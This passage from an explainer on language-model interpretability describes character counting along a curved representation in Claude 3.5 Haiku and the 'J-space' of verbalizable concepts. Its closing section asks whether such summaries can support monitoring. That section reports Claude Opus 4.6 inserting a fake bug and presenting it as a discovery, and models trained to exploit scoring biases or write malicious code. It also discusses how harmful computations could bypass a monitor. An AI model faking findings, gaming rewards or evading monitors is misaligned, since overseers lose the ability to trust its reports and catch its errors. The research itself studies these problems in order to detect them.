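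A linear probe, however, can only test for a property that someone has already thought to look for, because it needs labelled examples. Dictionary features can suggest which properties to look for, and they led researchers to one of the clearest low-dimensional accounts of a computation in a large language model.

### Counting characters along a curve

Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a model must track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They first tried probes and interventions without dictionary features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Using an attribution graph, they then found features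 that were each active over a particular range of character counts, such as 35 to 55.

The group averaged the activity after an early layer separately for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which followed a twisting curve. The curve has one intrinsic dimension, the count, but spans about six linear dimensions. Ten dictionary features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, with about two active at a time, much as place cells in a rodent's brain cover a track.

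The model stores the count in more than one dimension rather than along a straight line, although a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985 (it explained 98.5% of the variance). The extra dimensions help the model compare the count with the width of the line of text. An attention score is a sum of products, so if the count and the width were each a single number, the score would be count × width, which keeps rising with the count and has no peak near the end of the line of text.

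Now suppose that the model places both quantities on a circle, at angles of 2° per character, and that an attention head rotates one of them by the equivalent of five characters. The score becomes

score = cos(2° × (count − width + 5))

This is highest when five characters remain, whatever the width. The peak is very flat, though, because a count that is off by one still scores 0.9994. At 20° per character, that count would score 0.94, but the scores would repeat every 18 characters. Using both circles takes four dimensions and gives a sharper peak and no exact repeats within 150 characters. Waves of this kind explain at most 10% less of the variance in the model's curve than the same number of principal components, although the curve is not made of perfect circles.

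Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that perform this kind of rotation. The output of one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. Later in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

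Two interventions support this account. In the first, the group set the activity in the leading dimensions to zero and, as a comparison, removed random dimensions. Zeroing the leading dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they replaced the average pattern for the true count with the average for another count, at two tokens and in three adjacent layers. Changing only the six dimensions changed where the model broke the line.

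The summary is very good for this one variable. But the 95% figure covers only variation among the averages, and averaging removes almost everything else in the layer. Gurnee and colleagues also did not study how the model works out the intended width from several lines of different lengths, or how it allows for uncertainty in its own count. They relied on dictionary features for the choice of the next word, and found no geometric description of it.

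The count can also go wrong in ways that an analyst would not predict from the curve alone. Inserting "@@" into a line disrupted the prediction of a line break, to which the model had given a probability of 0.79. Some of the counting heads normally look back to the previous line break, but they also respond to "@@", which marks a starting point in records of changes to computer code. Most of the 180 character pairs the group tested had only a moderate effect. To explain the exceptions, an analyst has to know what else the heads do.

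T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports similar position features in openly available models. It also reports that automatically generated labels for these features often miss their role in counting, so interpreting even a good feature dictionary may require further experiments.

### The J-space

The character-count curve describes one variable. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) presents a broader summary, meant to cover whatever a model could put into words. The experiments mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

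For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity h would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the model's output weights gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding activity along the direction for "spider", for example, makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's role in one sentence.

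The J-space is the set of activity patterns that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can produce with positive weights. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together may span the whole space. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, stress that the J-space is not a linear subspace. The J-space is therefore a summary of the second kind, in which only a few entries from a long list are active.

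The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activity, yet changing it could change the model's answers. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers replaced activity along the "spider" direction with activity along the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

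To find out whether the rest of the activity could have the same effect, the researchers built representations of concepts without using the J-space. They then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and exchanged the parts separately:

| Task | Share of variance in the J-space part | Success when exchanging the J-space part | Success when exchanging the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
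| Naming an item the model has chosen | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question through an unstated step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

The first task counted as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. In the second task, the new answer had to be the most likely.

The naming result is partly built in, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on words. They also rescaled the two parts to equal size in that experiment, so it compares their effects at equal strength instead of their natural contributions. The result for unstated steps is more surprising, because the definition doesn't require unstated reasoning to use the same directions as the model's output. When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity at its original values, the success rate for the remainder fell from 28% to 6%. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through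 the J-space at later layers, so a summary of one layer can leave out activity that enters the summary at the next.

### What works without the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step almost to zero. The model also became much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. But it could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

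In a more specific test, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, still wrote fluent Spanish. The language was present in the J-space in both tasks, but only the model's answer about the language depended on it.

The character count is a clearer example. While the model was continuing a passage with lines of limited width, numbers rarely appeared in the J-space. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, number directions became active, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Each summary is useful for its own purpose, but neither could replace the model's full activity, because the J-space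 omits the counting that controls line breaks and the counting curve omits nearly everything in the J-space.

The J-space is incomplete even for the concepts it should cover. In a test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping one concept for another succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. The method has directions only for single tokens, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" but not the combined idea. It also shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. In roughly the first third of the layers, its results are mostly unreadable, and the researchers do not know whether the model or the method is responsible.

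Dehaene and colleagues point out that the figure of 25 active directions may also overstate how many separate ideas the model can hold, because several directions can belong to one idea. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any time. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also independently replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

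### Is a partial summary enough for monitoring?

A monitor only has to detect one kind of problem reliably, which is a much lower standard than reproducing the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues argue that several important goals, including detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, may require only a decent approximation of the model's true features. Their linear probe supports this for harmful requests, which it detects almost perfectly, and they expect such probes to be useful for monitoring the most advanced models with little computation.

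The J-space can reveal problems that are hidden in a model's output. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the J-space as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results without saying why, while "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were active in its J-space.

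The researchers behind the J-space reject the stronger claim that monitoring it is enough. Their experiments show that well-practised computations can bypass it, and so might harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough. A plan whose central idea has no single-token name might not show up clearly. They recommend using the J-space alongside other methods.

The two positions concern different risks. Smith and colleagues showed that a simple detector can work for a known problem with labelled examples. The J-space researchers are concerned about problems that leave no trace in the monitored part of the activity, so better detection there would not help. If 10% of harmful actions bypassed the J-space, a monitor that caught 99% of the others would miss about 11% overall, and one that caught all the others would still miss 10%.

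Nobody knows what percentage of cases a monitor misses, and it cannot be calculated from the cases the monitor catches. Researchers can look for missed cases by training models to misbehave and checking whether the monitor detects it. The J-space study did this with two models. One had learned to exploit the biases of its scoring system, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even on ordinary prompts. The other was disposed to write malicious code, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its J-space, also on ordinary prompts. Two successes are encouraging, but they are far too few to estimate how often such a monitor would fail, especially for behaviour that has become automatic.
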